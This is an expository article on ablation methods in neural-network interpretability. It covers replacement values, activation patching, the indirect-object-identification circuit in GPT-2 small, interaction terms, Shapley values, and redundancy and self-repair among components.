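# Critical, Redundant, Replaceable and Synergistic Components in Neural Networks: What Ablation Can and Cannot Identify

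## How ablation measures what a component does

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many simple connected units. Training sets the strengths of the connections, but nobody specifies what each unit should do, so even the people who built a network usually cannot tell what a given part does. The simplest way to find out is ablation, which means disabling one part of the trained network, running the network again on the same inputs, and measuring how much its behaviour worsens or changes.

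Ablating one component at a time works well for a component that does its job alone, but many do not. A critical component is one whose ablation alone has a large effect. Redundant components form a group that can lose some members with little harm, but losing all of them does a lot of harm. Ablating a replaceable component does harm, but putting another component in its place can undo it. Synergistic components contribute only, or mainly, when every member of their group is working. A neutral component contributes nothing, regardless of what else is ablated. Ablating components one at a time gives a single number for each, which is not enough to distinguish these five cases.

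Ablation of neural networks draws on both neuroscience and pruning, the removal of parts to make a network smaller. Neuroscientists have long damaged nerve tissue in a controlled way to see which abilities suffer, and Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the practice to image classifiers. Silencing a single neuron in a living brain is technically difficult, but in an artificial network an experimenter can silence any unit and record how every other unit responds (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*). In the pruning literature, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization*, from the late 1980s, defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. They wanted the measure both for trimming networks and for understanding them. Le Cun, Denker and Solla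 similarly defined the "saliency" of a single parameter as the change in the training objective when one deletes it. A unit whose removal changes nothing can be pruned, but explaining the network still requires finding out whether that unit does nothing or does the same job as another.

### What counts as a component

A component is any part of a network that an experimenter can intervene on separately. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) mentions single neurons, attention heads, entire layers, and directions in the space of activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output).

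Much of the evidence comes from attention heads, which are components of the transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer adds to that stream. Its attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and its MLP block (a small network of ordinary units) works on each position separately. At the end, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token that could come next. A higher logit means a more probable token. Because each head adds its output to the stream, an experimenter can overwrite one head's output and let everything after it recompute as usual.

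Researchers choose how large a component to ablate. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with large components and moving to smaller ones. A component's role applies only at the level tested. For example, two heads in one layer that back each other up are each redundant, but the layer containing both may well be critical.

### What goes in the component's place

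Later parts of the network use the component's output, so an experimenter who removes that output has to supply another value in its place. We write Z(x) for the component's original output on input x.

Zero ablation replaces Z(x) with 0. It is the easiest variant to implement, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may rely on the component's usual output as a constant offset. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) suspected this in *Interpretability in the Wild* when zero ablation gave them noisy results, and used mean ablation instead, which replaces Z(x) with the average of Z over a reference set of inputs. The average keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes what varies. If a head always outputs a name, later layers still receive the signal that a name is coming, but not which name it is.

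Resample ablation replaces a component's output with Z(x′), its output on another input x′ drawn at random. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives the usual argument for this method, which is that zeros and means can both be far from anything the network actually produces. The result of a single draw is noisy, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, took replacement values from 15 alternative prompts and averaged the results. They stress that this differs from mean ablation, which averages the activations first and runs the network once.

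Mean ablation and resampling can give different measures of a component's importance. Suppose a component outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and a later part squares what it receives. The intact result is always 1. Mean ablation supplies 0, which the component never outputs, and the result falls to 0 on every input. Resampling supplies +1 or −1, and the result stays at 1. The component therefore matters a great deal under mean ablation and not at all under resampling. Both results are correct, because the network depends on the size of the component's output but not on its sign.

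Li and Janson distinguish two ways that ablation does damage, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm that the replacement value itself causes, by making the network treat the input as a different one or by putting later layers into a state they were not trained to handle. Researchers are usually interested only in deletion, but spoofing seems to make up most of what the standard variants measure. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and compared the standard variants with optimal ablation, which inserts whichever constant does the least damage. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the damage under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. The least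 harmful constant carries no information about the input either, so lost information cannot explain the additional damage under the other methods. An ablation effect therefore depends on both the component and the replacement value, and two studies that chose different values have not measured quite the same thing.

### Noising and denoising

A more targeted approach uses a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome", and the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in".

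To noise a component, the experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves the component's activation, then runs the model on the clean prompt and overwrites the component's activation with the saved one. If "Rome" disappears from the output, the clean activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour. To denoise the component, the experimenter saves its activation from the clean run and inserts it into the corrupted run. If "Rome" comes back, the clean activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising is thus a form of ablation with a carefully chosen source for the replacement activation, while denoising is closer to a repair.

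Both are called activation patching. Related techniques include causal tracing, causal mediation analysis and interchange intervention. Geiger (2025) describes many of these techniques within one theory of interventions on causal models.

Noising and denoising a component can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising either component breaks the answer. Denoising the head doesn't restore it, because "Peace" is still missing, but denoising the neuron does, because its saved activation already includes the effects of the earlier clean components. Successful denoising can therefore identify a late component but miss the earlier ones.

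Either way, the experiment can detect only components that handle the difference between the prompts. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching will miss any component that makes the answer a country. But matched prompts cause less spoofing, because similar prompts put the network into similar states. Li and Janson also ranked the components of GPT-2 small by noising with matched prompts, and compared that ranking with those from other ablation variants. Mean and resample ablation agreed with it fairly well (rank correlations of about 0.83), zero ablation much less (0.59). The ranking of components varies less between methods than the size of the effects does, at least when zero ablation is excluded.

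### The IOI task

The standard test case in this field is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues chose it because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

They studied GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. A head's label gives its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so 9.9 and L9H9 are the same head. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Heimersheim and Nanda favour this measure because heads that raise both names' logits equally don't affect it, though they warn that it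 can also rise because the wrong answer's logit fell.

Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | What they do in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token, induction and duplicate token heads (three groups) | 9 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Use that information to turn the name movers away from "John" |
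| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers the score |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are gone |

"Interpretability in the Wild" used mean ablation, with means taken over pABC, a set of sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Means over ordinary indirect object identification (IOI) sentences would have preserved the information that one name repeats, since every such sentence repeats a name. Surprisingly, ablating all the name movers together reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

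### Single effects, joint effects and the interaction term

Let A be any set of components. The ablation effect c(A) is the amount by which a chosen measure of the network's behaviour worsens or changes when an experimenter ablates everything in A. For a score that should be high, such as the logit difference,

c(A) = score of the intact model − score with A ablated.

The effect c is positive when ablation lowers the score. It can also be negative, since ablating a negative name mover raises the score. Mozer and Smolensky's relevance is an early version of c for a single unit, measured in error instead of score. McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their figures need a change of sign to be compared with c.

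Joint ablation means ablating two or more components at the same time, and its outcome need not follow from the single effects. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well on IOI after losing any one MLP block except the first, while losing all the blocks after the first made the task impossible. For two components i and j, the interaction term expresses the discrepancy:

J(i,j) = c({i,j}) − c({i}) − c({j}).

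Regrouped as [c({i,j}) − c({i})] − c({j}), it is the change in j's effect once i is already gone. A positive J means that j matters more in i's absence, as a backup would. A negative J means that j matters less, as happens when j needs i in order to be of any use. At zero the two effects just add up. (Some authors define the term with the opposite sign.)

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measures J on the IOI heads, with the same sign as here. Ablating the backup head L10H2 lowers the logit difference by 0.05 when done alone and by 0.31 when the name movers are already ablated, so J is +0.26 with the name movers taken as one component. J is negative, as low as −0.503, for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine heads that detect the repeated name, which fits a chain in which the later head depends on the earlier one. J can also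 be positive in very small networks. In a digit classifier with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, Meyes and colleagues found that ablating two units together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

Groups of three or more components can also interact. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that c(A) equals the sum of the single effects in A, plus J for every pair in A, plus a further term for every larger group. Since each of n components can be working or ablated, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs but 2ⁿ possible ablations, counting the one that leaves everything intact. Testing all 10,296 pairs of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small is manageable, but testing all of the roughly 2 × 10⁴³ sets is not. Even the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues judged a full search intractable and tested samples.

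### A seven-part example

An invented network with seven components is small enough to work out in full. Its intact score is 10. A contributes 4. R1 and R2 together contribute 2 as long as at least one of them works. S1 and S2 contribute 3, but only if both work. T contributes 1. D is a standby copy of T and contributes nothing until someone puts it in T's place. With each lower-case letter equal to 1 while its component works and 0 after ablation,

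score = 4a + 2·max(r1, r2) + 3·s1·s2 + t.

D has no letter in the formula because in its standby position it affects nothing.

| Component | Single effect c | Nonzero pair term |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | none |
| R1 | 0 | J(R1,R2) = +2 |
| R2 | 0 | J(R1,R2) = +2 |
| S1 | 3 | J(S1,S2) = −3 |
| S2 | 3 | J(S1,S2) = −3 |
| T | 1 | none |
| D | 0 | none |

Ablating R1 and R2 together lowers the score by 2, although ablating either one alone has no effect, so J = 2 − 0 − 0 = +2. Ablating S1 and S2 together lowers the score by 3, the same as ablating either one alone, so J = 3 − 3 − 3 = −3. The other 19 of the 21 pairs have J = 0. The single effects add up to 11, which is more than the network's whole score of 10. Adding the two nonzero pair terms corrects the total: 11 + 2 − 3 = 10.

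Single ablation cannot distinguish R1 from D. Ablating either one alone does no harm, so a pruner would remove either. S1, with an effect of 3, is critical in the sense that losing it does large harm, not much less than losing A. But S1 contributes nothing without S2, whereas A contributes 4 regardless of which other components are present. Experiments that ablate one component at a time cannot reveal this difference.

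We can also ablate all seven components, which reduces the score to 0, and then restore one at a time. Restoring A raises the score by 4, restoring R1 or R2 raises it by 2, and restoring T raises it by 1. Restoring S1, S2 or D has no effect. Unlike ablating one component from the intact network, this method distinguishes R1 from D but not S1 from D. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same pattern with logic gates. Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate, where the output needs both, and denoising finds both inputs of an OR gate, where either is enough.

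Adding D to any set of ablated components leaves the effect of that set unchanged, so D looks neutral across all 128 possible ablations, and all its pair terms, including the one with T, are 0. To show that D can replace T, an experimenter has to ablate T, which lowers the score to 9, and then move D into T's place, which raises the score back to 10.

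## Critical components

A component i is critical if its single effect, c({i}), reaches some threshold, and the threshold is a convention. *AblateCell* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents for running ablations on software models of biological cells, counts a component as critical if removing it changes the score by at least 5%, up or down. In the seven-part network, whose score is 10, the 5% threshold makes A, S1, S2 and T critical. A threshold of 20% would exclude T.

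The effect of ablating a component depends on the task, the measure of performance, the inputs and the replacement value. For example, ablating a component that the network needs on one input in a hundred will hardly change average performance over all inputs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which splits a network's weights into small pieces, therefore defines importance separately for each input. A piece is unimportant on an input to the extent that one can ablate it without changing the network's output on that input.

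Under this definition, "unimportant" is a much stronger claim than "not critical". A small single effect is not enough, because the output has to stay the same whether the experimenter ablates all the unimportant pieces, only some of them, or each of them partway. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies the same standard. There are far too many combinations to try, so its method draws some at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible. Ablating all the unimportant pieces at once would be too weak a test, because removing two pieces that push the output in opposite directions can leave it unchanged. In the seven-part network, R1, R2 and D each have a single effect of 0. R1 and D pass the stricter test together, but R1 and R2 do not.

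### Necessary, sufficient, and doing the computation

A large single effect shows that the intact network needs the component. In the seven-part network, S1 is necessary in this sense but not sufficient, while R1 is sufficient for its 2 points but not necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes the same point about networks that store information redundantly, where a component can be important even if ablating it has no effect, and unnecessary even if patching it succeeds.

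A component may also be necessary without doing the computation itself. It may only pass on an earlier component's result or supply a constant that later layers rely on. *Beyond Importance* (2026) tries to tell whether a component carries content that the task uses by comparing the effect of swapping in its activation from a different input with the effect of deleting the activation, either by setting it to zero or by setting it to its mean. If the swap changes the output more than deletion does, the paper infers that the component carries task content, because the wrong content disrupts the output more than no content. When GPT-2 small recalled facts, its first MLP block ranked highest under all three interventions. For the two groups of components the paper focuses on, swapping had a larger effect than either kind of deletion. Li and Janson would count that additional damage as spoofing,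 which interferes with measuring importance, but *Beyond Importance* uses it as evidence of task content.

Ablation also shows only that a component is necessary with the network's current weights, not that the task requires it. Meyes and colleagues ablated a quarter of the filters (units that look for one pattern across the whole image) in either of the two most sensitive layers of VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier. They then retrained the network, and after one pass through the training data its accuracy was within a percentage point of the original. Even after repeated rounds had removed about 80% of a layer's filters, retraining brought the accuracy back to within 4 points.

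### The dispute over selective units

Much of the early work on single units asked whether the units that look meaningful are also the ones that matter. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, studied class selectivity, which is how strongly a unit favours one class of images. They measured it as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

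where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A selectivity of 0 means that the unit responds equally to every class, and 1 means that it responds to only one.

Morcos and colleagues set units to zero in three image classifiers and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095. In 11-layer networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, selective units were no more important than others. The researchers concluded that highly selective units might harm performance, and that trying to understand a network by studying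 them could be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but also measured the loss of accuracy for each class. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Ablating a unit that responds to beds lowered its overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy is the average over all classes, so a loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers it by 0.06 points. In the last convolutional layer, ablating any one of more than half the units lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, but ablating a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

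Almost any disturbance looks serious when judged by the worst-hit of 365 classes, so these figures need a control. Zhou and colleagues ablated random directions, each a mixture of many units, and found less damage to individual classes than when they ablated real units. They confirmed that selectivity predicts overall damage poorly, but found that it predicts damage to the worst-hit class well. The two studies are compatible, since the bed unit is critical for recognising youth hostels but not for average accuracy.

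Single units can matter much more in a small network. Meyes and colleagues started with a digit classifier that was 94.6% accurate and ablated the 20 units in its first hidden layer one at a time. Ablating one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while ablating another lowered it by only 1.4. A third unit, whose ablation lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, mattered almost only for the digit 1. Ablating a fourth lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points, so even the sign of an ablation effect can depend on the measure.

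Later work also examined training, because ablation shows what happens when a network loses a unit it had during training, but not whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) added a term to the training objective that encourages or discourages selectivity. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* found that selective neurons appear within the first few passes through the data, when ablating them does harm, and then mostly recede. Discouraging selectivity in that early phase interfered with successful training. Selective units in a finished network may be left over from early training, which would fit the weak correlations that Morcos and colleagues found.

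*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) applies "critical" to small sets of neurons in large language models, rather than to neurons with large individual effects. Masking a whole set makes the model collapse, but masking any one of its neurons has little effect. Under the definitions used here, those neurons are redundant.

### False positives and optimal ablation

Spoofing, the harm that a replacement value itself does, can make a component look critical even when the network hardly uses the information that component carries. In an example from Li and Janson, a network has to choose between two answers and relies entirely on one component to do so. Without that component's information, the network should give each answer a probability of 0.5. If the experimenter instead inserts the value the component takes when the other answer is correct, the network gives the wrong answer with certainty.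 Li and Janson measure the damage by KL divergence, which expresses how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is about 0.69 in the first case and infinite in the second, although the experimenter has removed the same information both times.

Optimal ablation reduces this harm by inserting the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M_a(x), M(x))].

Optimal ablation fixes a component's output at the constant a* that minimizes E[L(M(x), M_a(x))], where M(x) is the intact model's output on input x, M_a(x) is its output with the component fixed at a, L is the KL divergence between the two, and E is the average over inputs. Li and Janson search for a* by starting from the component's mean and adjusting it step by step to reduce the damage. No replacement that ignores the current input can do better than a*. The expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the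 damages from the constants it might use, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. For the component that outputs +1 or −1 before a later part squares it, a* would be one of those two values, and the ablation would show no effect.

In their comparison on GPT-2 small, which used the IOI task, Li and Janson also report the average damage over all components. The last column below is the average under optimal ablation divided by the average under each method.

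| Replacement value | Average damage | Optimal as share of average |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 6% |
| Another random input | 0.0559 | 6% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 9% |
| Matched prompt | 0.0296 | 12% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

These shares are much lower than those for the median component, such as 88.9% with matched prompts. Components with large effects weigh more in an average, so the other methods must overstate damage most for the components that look most critical. Optimal ablation gave the ranking closest to that from matched prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.907.

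Optimal ablation can also understate a component's importance. Li and Janson acknowledge that the chosen constant might activate a mechanism that the intact model does not rely on. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. But GPT-2 small has eight backup name movers for IOI, so this possibility is hard to rule out.

The simple ablation method that does the least damage varies between networks. Morcos and colleagues found that zero ablation did less damage than mean ablation in their CIFAR-10 networks, the opposite of the result for GPT-2 small. This is probably because units in those image classifiers output zero when the pattern they detect is absent, so later layers often receive zeros anyway. One precaution is to repeat an experiment with another replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, runs its main experiments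 with both zero and mean ablation.

False negatives can still arise with better replacement values, because other components can compensate for the ablated one (self-repair). *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well the backup heads for IOI can be identified by ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone. The ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time with zero ablation and 75% with mean ablation, compared with 50% for guessing.

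### When weights and gradients agree with ablation

Ablating every component takes many runs of the network, and there are cheaper ways to estimate importance. A gradient gives the rate at which the score changes when a component's activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the distance between the original activation Z and the replacement Z′ gives an estimate of the ablation effect:

c({i}) ≈ (Z − Z′) × (gradient of the score with respect to Z).

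This is accurate if the score changes along a nearly straight line between Z and Z′. The size of a component's weights is a cruder guide, but large weights usually produce large signals, and training tends to change the weights of units that the network uses. Meyes and colleagues trained 20 more digit classifiers and examined 400 units. Ablating a unit tended to reduce accuracy more if its incoming weights had moved further from their random starting values. Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of a unit's absolute weights predicted both its overall effect and its effect on the most affected class.

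Weight size, a gradient-based score and single ablation agree best on components that make a large contribution of their own. Tomaszewski (2026) built critical components of this kind into a test network in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, and all three measures ranked them perfectly.

Gradients and ablation can disagree when the response is nonlinear. Suppose a component outputs 3 to a later part that passes on its input only up to a maximum of 1. Changing the 3 slightly makes no difference, so the gradient is 0, but setting it to 0 removes the component's whole contribution. Weight size can also mislead, because it does not indicate whether anything uses a component's output. For example, D, as a copy of T, would have the same incoming weights as T, yet ablating D has no effect.

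Even when the measures agree, they may miss the same dependence between components. In the seven-part network, the score contains the term 3·s1·s2. Its gradient with respect to s1 is 3·s2, which is 3 while S2 works. This equals the single effect of S1, and the gradient shows no more than single ablation does about how that effect depends on S2.

### Averaging over many ablations

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, measure a component's effect in many partly ablated networks as well as in the intact one. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Let V(S) be the network's score when only the components in S work, and let n be the number of components. The value of component i is

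φ_i = (1/n) × Σ [V(S with i added) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|),

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. Equivalently, the experimenter ablates everything, restores the components one at a time in random order, and records how much the score rises when i returns. The average over all orders is φ_i.

The Shapley value is the only division of the total score that meets three conditions. A component that never makes a difference gets 0, interchangeable components get equal values, and if the score is the sum of two measures, each component's value is the sum of its values for those measures.

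Exact calculation is impossible for a large network. Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values of 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, by sampling random orders and mean-ablating the missing filters. They skipped measurements in networks too damaged to work, where adding one more filter makes almost no difference. This cut the computation nearly tenfold, which suggests that most of the partly ablated networks were useless and that the values mainly reflect the lightly damaged ones.

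Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters did not change accuracy. Random filters are a weak comparison, but Shapley values also did better than conductance, a gradient-based measure. Accuracy fell to chance after removing the top 30 filters by Shapley value, compared with about twice as many by conductance. For individual classes, removing filters chosen by Shapley value also did more damage than removing filters chosen by weight size or by the effect of removing each one alone. These experiments removed filters in sets, so they do not show that each filter in a set is critical on its own.

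The values depend on the task, as single effects do. Ghorbani and Zou also computed them for an attacker's success in fooling Inception-v3 with slightly altered images. The resulting ranking of filters correlated at only 0.3 with the ranking for ordinary accuracy.

The seven-part network is small enough for exact values:

| Component | Single effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| R1 and R2 | 0 each | 1 each |
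| S1 and S2 | 3 each | 1.5 each |
| T | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 10 |

Restoring the first of R1 and R2 adds 2 points, and restoring the other adds nothing, so each averages 1. For S1 and S2, restoring the second adds all 3 points, so each averages 1.5. Unlike single ablation, averaging shows that R1 contributes and D does not, and it counts the contribution of S1 and S2 only once.

In a network like this one, where only pairs interact, the Shapley value follows directly from the single effect and the interaction terms:

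φ_i = c({i}) + ½ × (sum of J(i,j) over all other components j).

The formula gives each component a single number, so components with different roles can get the same value. R1 and T both get 1, although losing T does harm and losing R1 does not. If R1 and R2 contributed 3 points instead of 2, each would get 1.5, the same as S1 and S2, even though J would be +3 for one pair and −3 for the other. D gets 0 even though it could replace T.

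### What a large single effect leaves open

Three different components could each have a single effect of 3. The first contributes 3 points on its own, the second belongs to a pair like S1 and S2, and the third has an unused copy elsewhere in the network, as T has in D. Using more inputs or a better replacement value would make each measurement more accurate, but all three effects would still be 3.

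Researchers can tell them apart with a further intervention, either ablating the paired component's partner first or moving the unused copy into the place of the component it duplicates. Both tests require finding the right second component, and for one attention head in GPT-2 small, that means 143 other heads to check.

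## Redundant components

A group G of components is redundant if ablating any one member alone has a small effect but ablating all of them together has a large effect, c(G). Sparing any one member should also reduce the damage, so that the group contains no idle components. For a pair, both single effects are small and J is large and positive.

Ablating neurons one at a time misses groups of redundant neurons, so Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) ablated them cumulatively in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, removing one after another without restoring any. In their small image classifiers, removing a single neuron often made almost no difference, but cumulative ablation often harmed performance more than the sum of the individual effects.

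Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, measured this excess in ten small transformers trained to sort lists of numbers. From each network's 20 components, Ye selected those that ranked at least six places higher by gradient size than by single ablation. Ablating one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, and ablating all of a network's selected components together lowered it by 43.8. Ye calls this a fourteenfold excess, dividing the joint effect by the average single effect rather than by the sum of the single effects. The ten networks had 35 such attention heads in total, so the single effects in one network would add up to roughly 11 points, and the excess is nearer fourfold. The excess also varied widely between networks. In one, the single effects were about zero and joint ablation lowered accuracy from 73% to 0%. In another, the average single effect was 9 points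 and joint ablation lowered accuracy by only 14, less than the sum of two such effects.

Measuring ablation effects by accuracy can exaggerate redundancy. Suppose the right answer leads the alternatives by 2, and each of two components adds 1.5 to that lead. Removing either component leaves a lead of 0.5, so the answer stays right, but removing both leaves −1 and makes it wrong. The pair looks perfectly redundant in accuracy, even though the two effects on the lead add up and J computed from the lead is 0. Ye counted a list as correct only if every number was in place, so some of the excess may come from the measure.

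Overlap can also be partial. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a later year. Ablating its second MLP block lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops (J = +0.216). Losing either block does harm, but each covers part of what the other does.

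### Duplicates, backups and neutral components

An active duplicate already does the shared work in the intact network. A dormant backup starts only after a loss. Switching components on and off cannot separate the two. If a backup B contributes 2 points only when a primary component P is gone, then

score = 2p + 2(1 − p)b.

When p and b are each 0 or 1, this equals 2·max(p, b), which is also the formula for R1 and R2 in the seven-part network. Every possible set of ablations therefore gives identical results for the two pairs.

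To tell whether B is an active duplicate or a dormant backup, an experimenter has to examine B itself. One way is to compare its output before and after ablating P. Another is to freeze B, which means holding it at its output from the intact network while ablating P. The score then stays at 2 if B is an active duplicate but falls to 0 if B is a dormant backup, because freezing prevents it from becoming active.

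A neutral component also has a single effect of 0, but ablating it makes no difference whichever other components have been ablated. Proving that a component is neutral would require testing it with every combination of other components ablated, whereas one joint ablation can prove that it is not.

Testing every pair is not enough. Suppose the network has a third copy, R3, so that the group contributes 2·max(r1, r2, r3). Ablating any one copy costs nothing and ablating any two costs nothing, so J = 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 for every pair. Three neutral components would produce exactly the same measurements. Only ablating all three reveals the 2 points, which appear in the third-order term:

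c({R1,R2,R3}) − (sum of the three pair effects) + (sum of the three single effects) = 2 − 0 + 0 = 2.

In general, k interchangeable copies stay hidden until an experimenter ablates all k at once. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 487,344 groups of three and about 17 million groups of four. The search is much easier if the experimenter already knows some of the copies. For example, if the experimenter ablates R1 and R2 first, ablating R3 lowers the score by 2 points.

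Redundancy can also disappear during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows two attention heads in Pythia-14M, a very small language model with published training snapshots. The heads attend to the word that settles the meaning of an ambiguous word. At step 2,000, ablating both heads did much more damage to their layer's representations than ablating either alone. By the last snapshots, ablating just one of them did nearly as much damage as ablating both.

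### Self-repair in language models

Researchers know about dormant backups mostly from studying self-repair, in which other components change their output after an ablation and make up for part of the loss. The founding studies date from 2022 to 2024.

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by ablating the three name movers and then measuring each remaining head's direct effect on the logits. This measure excludes any influence that passes through other heads. They listed eight heads whose direct effect exceeded 2%, a cut-off they called arbitrary. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues described compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, and named it the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLP blocks lower the score of the model's top-ranked token.

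Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, identified two mechanisms of self-repair. The first is normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes logits. When an ablation removes a large contribution, this rescaling enlarges whatever remains. The second is a small number of neurons in late layers that normally counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less once that head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

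Newer measurements suggest that normalisation plays a small part, at least in the cases tested. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated its IOI ablations with the rescaling factors held at their intact values, and the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in effect. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation.

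Ahmad and colleagues also propose a single explanation. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they moved their activations gradually from the normal value (λ = 1) to the value on a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured how much other components contributed to the verdict:

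contribution of r = own_r + γ_r·λ.

If the slope γ_r is negative, r contributes more as the core's signal weakens. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Many of these components oppose the verdict in the intact model, so weakening the core weakens their opposition. On this account, the ablation releases a coupling that already existed, and nothing new switches on.

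If a backup stayed idle until the damage reached some level, the line would bend there. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the response at two intermediate values with a median error of 9% of each component's range, which is evidence against a sharp switch. A curve fitted the intermediate values even better, so the response is smooth but perhaps not exactly linear. The backup heads in the IOI circuit also become active by degrees. *Conditional Co-Ablation* scaled down the name movers' output in four equal steps, and the average harm from ablating a backup head rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

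The eight backup heads do only part of the repair. In the same paper's measurements, removing the name movers raised the backups' direct contribution to the logit difference by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the 133 other heads by 1.16, from −0.77 to +0.39. Part of this second gain probably comes from the negative name mover L10H7, which lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to predict. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that L10H7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but raises it by 0.27 once the name movers are gone. Its J with them is therefore about +1.52, larger than that of any backup head, even though it does not duplicate another component.

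### Conditional co-ablation

The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* starts from a set S of primary components that the analyst already knows. It then looks for components whose ablation matters more once S is gone. Let z_A be the list of logits for all tokens with the set A ablated, and z_∅ the list for the intact model. A candidate u has two effects:

d(u) = z_∅ − z_{u}, with S working;

d(u|S) = z_S − z_{S and u}, with S ablated.

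Its score is the growth in size from the first to the second:

score(u) = E(d(u|S)) − E(d(u)).

The size of a change v is

E(v) = average over inputs of Σ_k p_k·(v_k − v̄)²,

where p_k is the intact model's probability for token k, v_k is the change in that token's logit, and v̄ is the average change weighted by the same probabilities. Subtracting v̄ removes any shift common to all the logits, which would leave the probabilities as they were. The measure gives more weight to likely tokens and needs no information about which answer is right.

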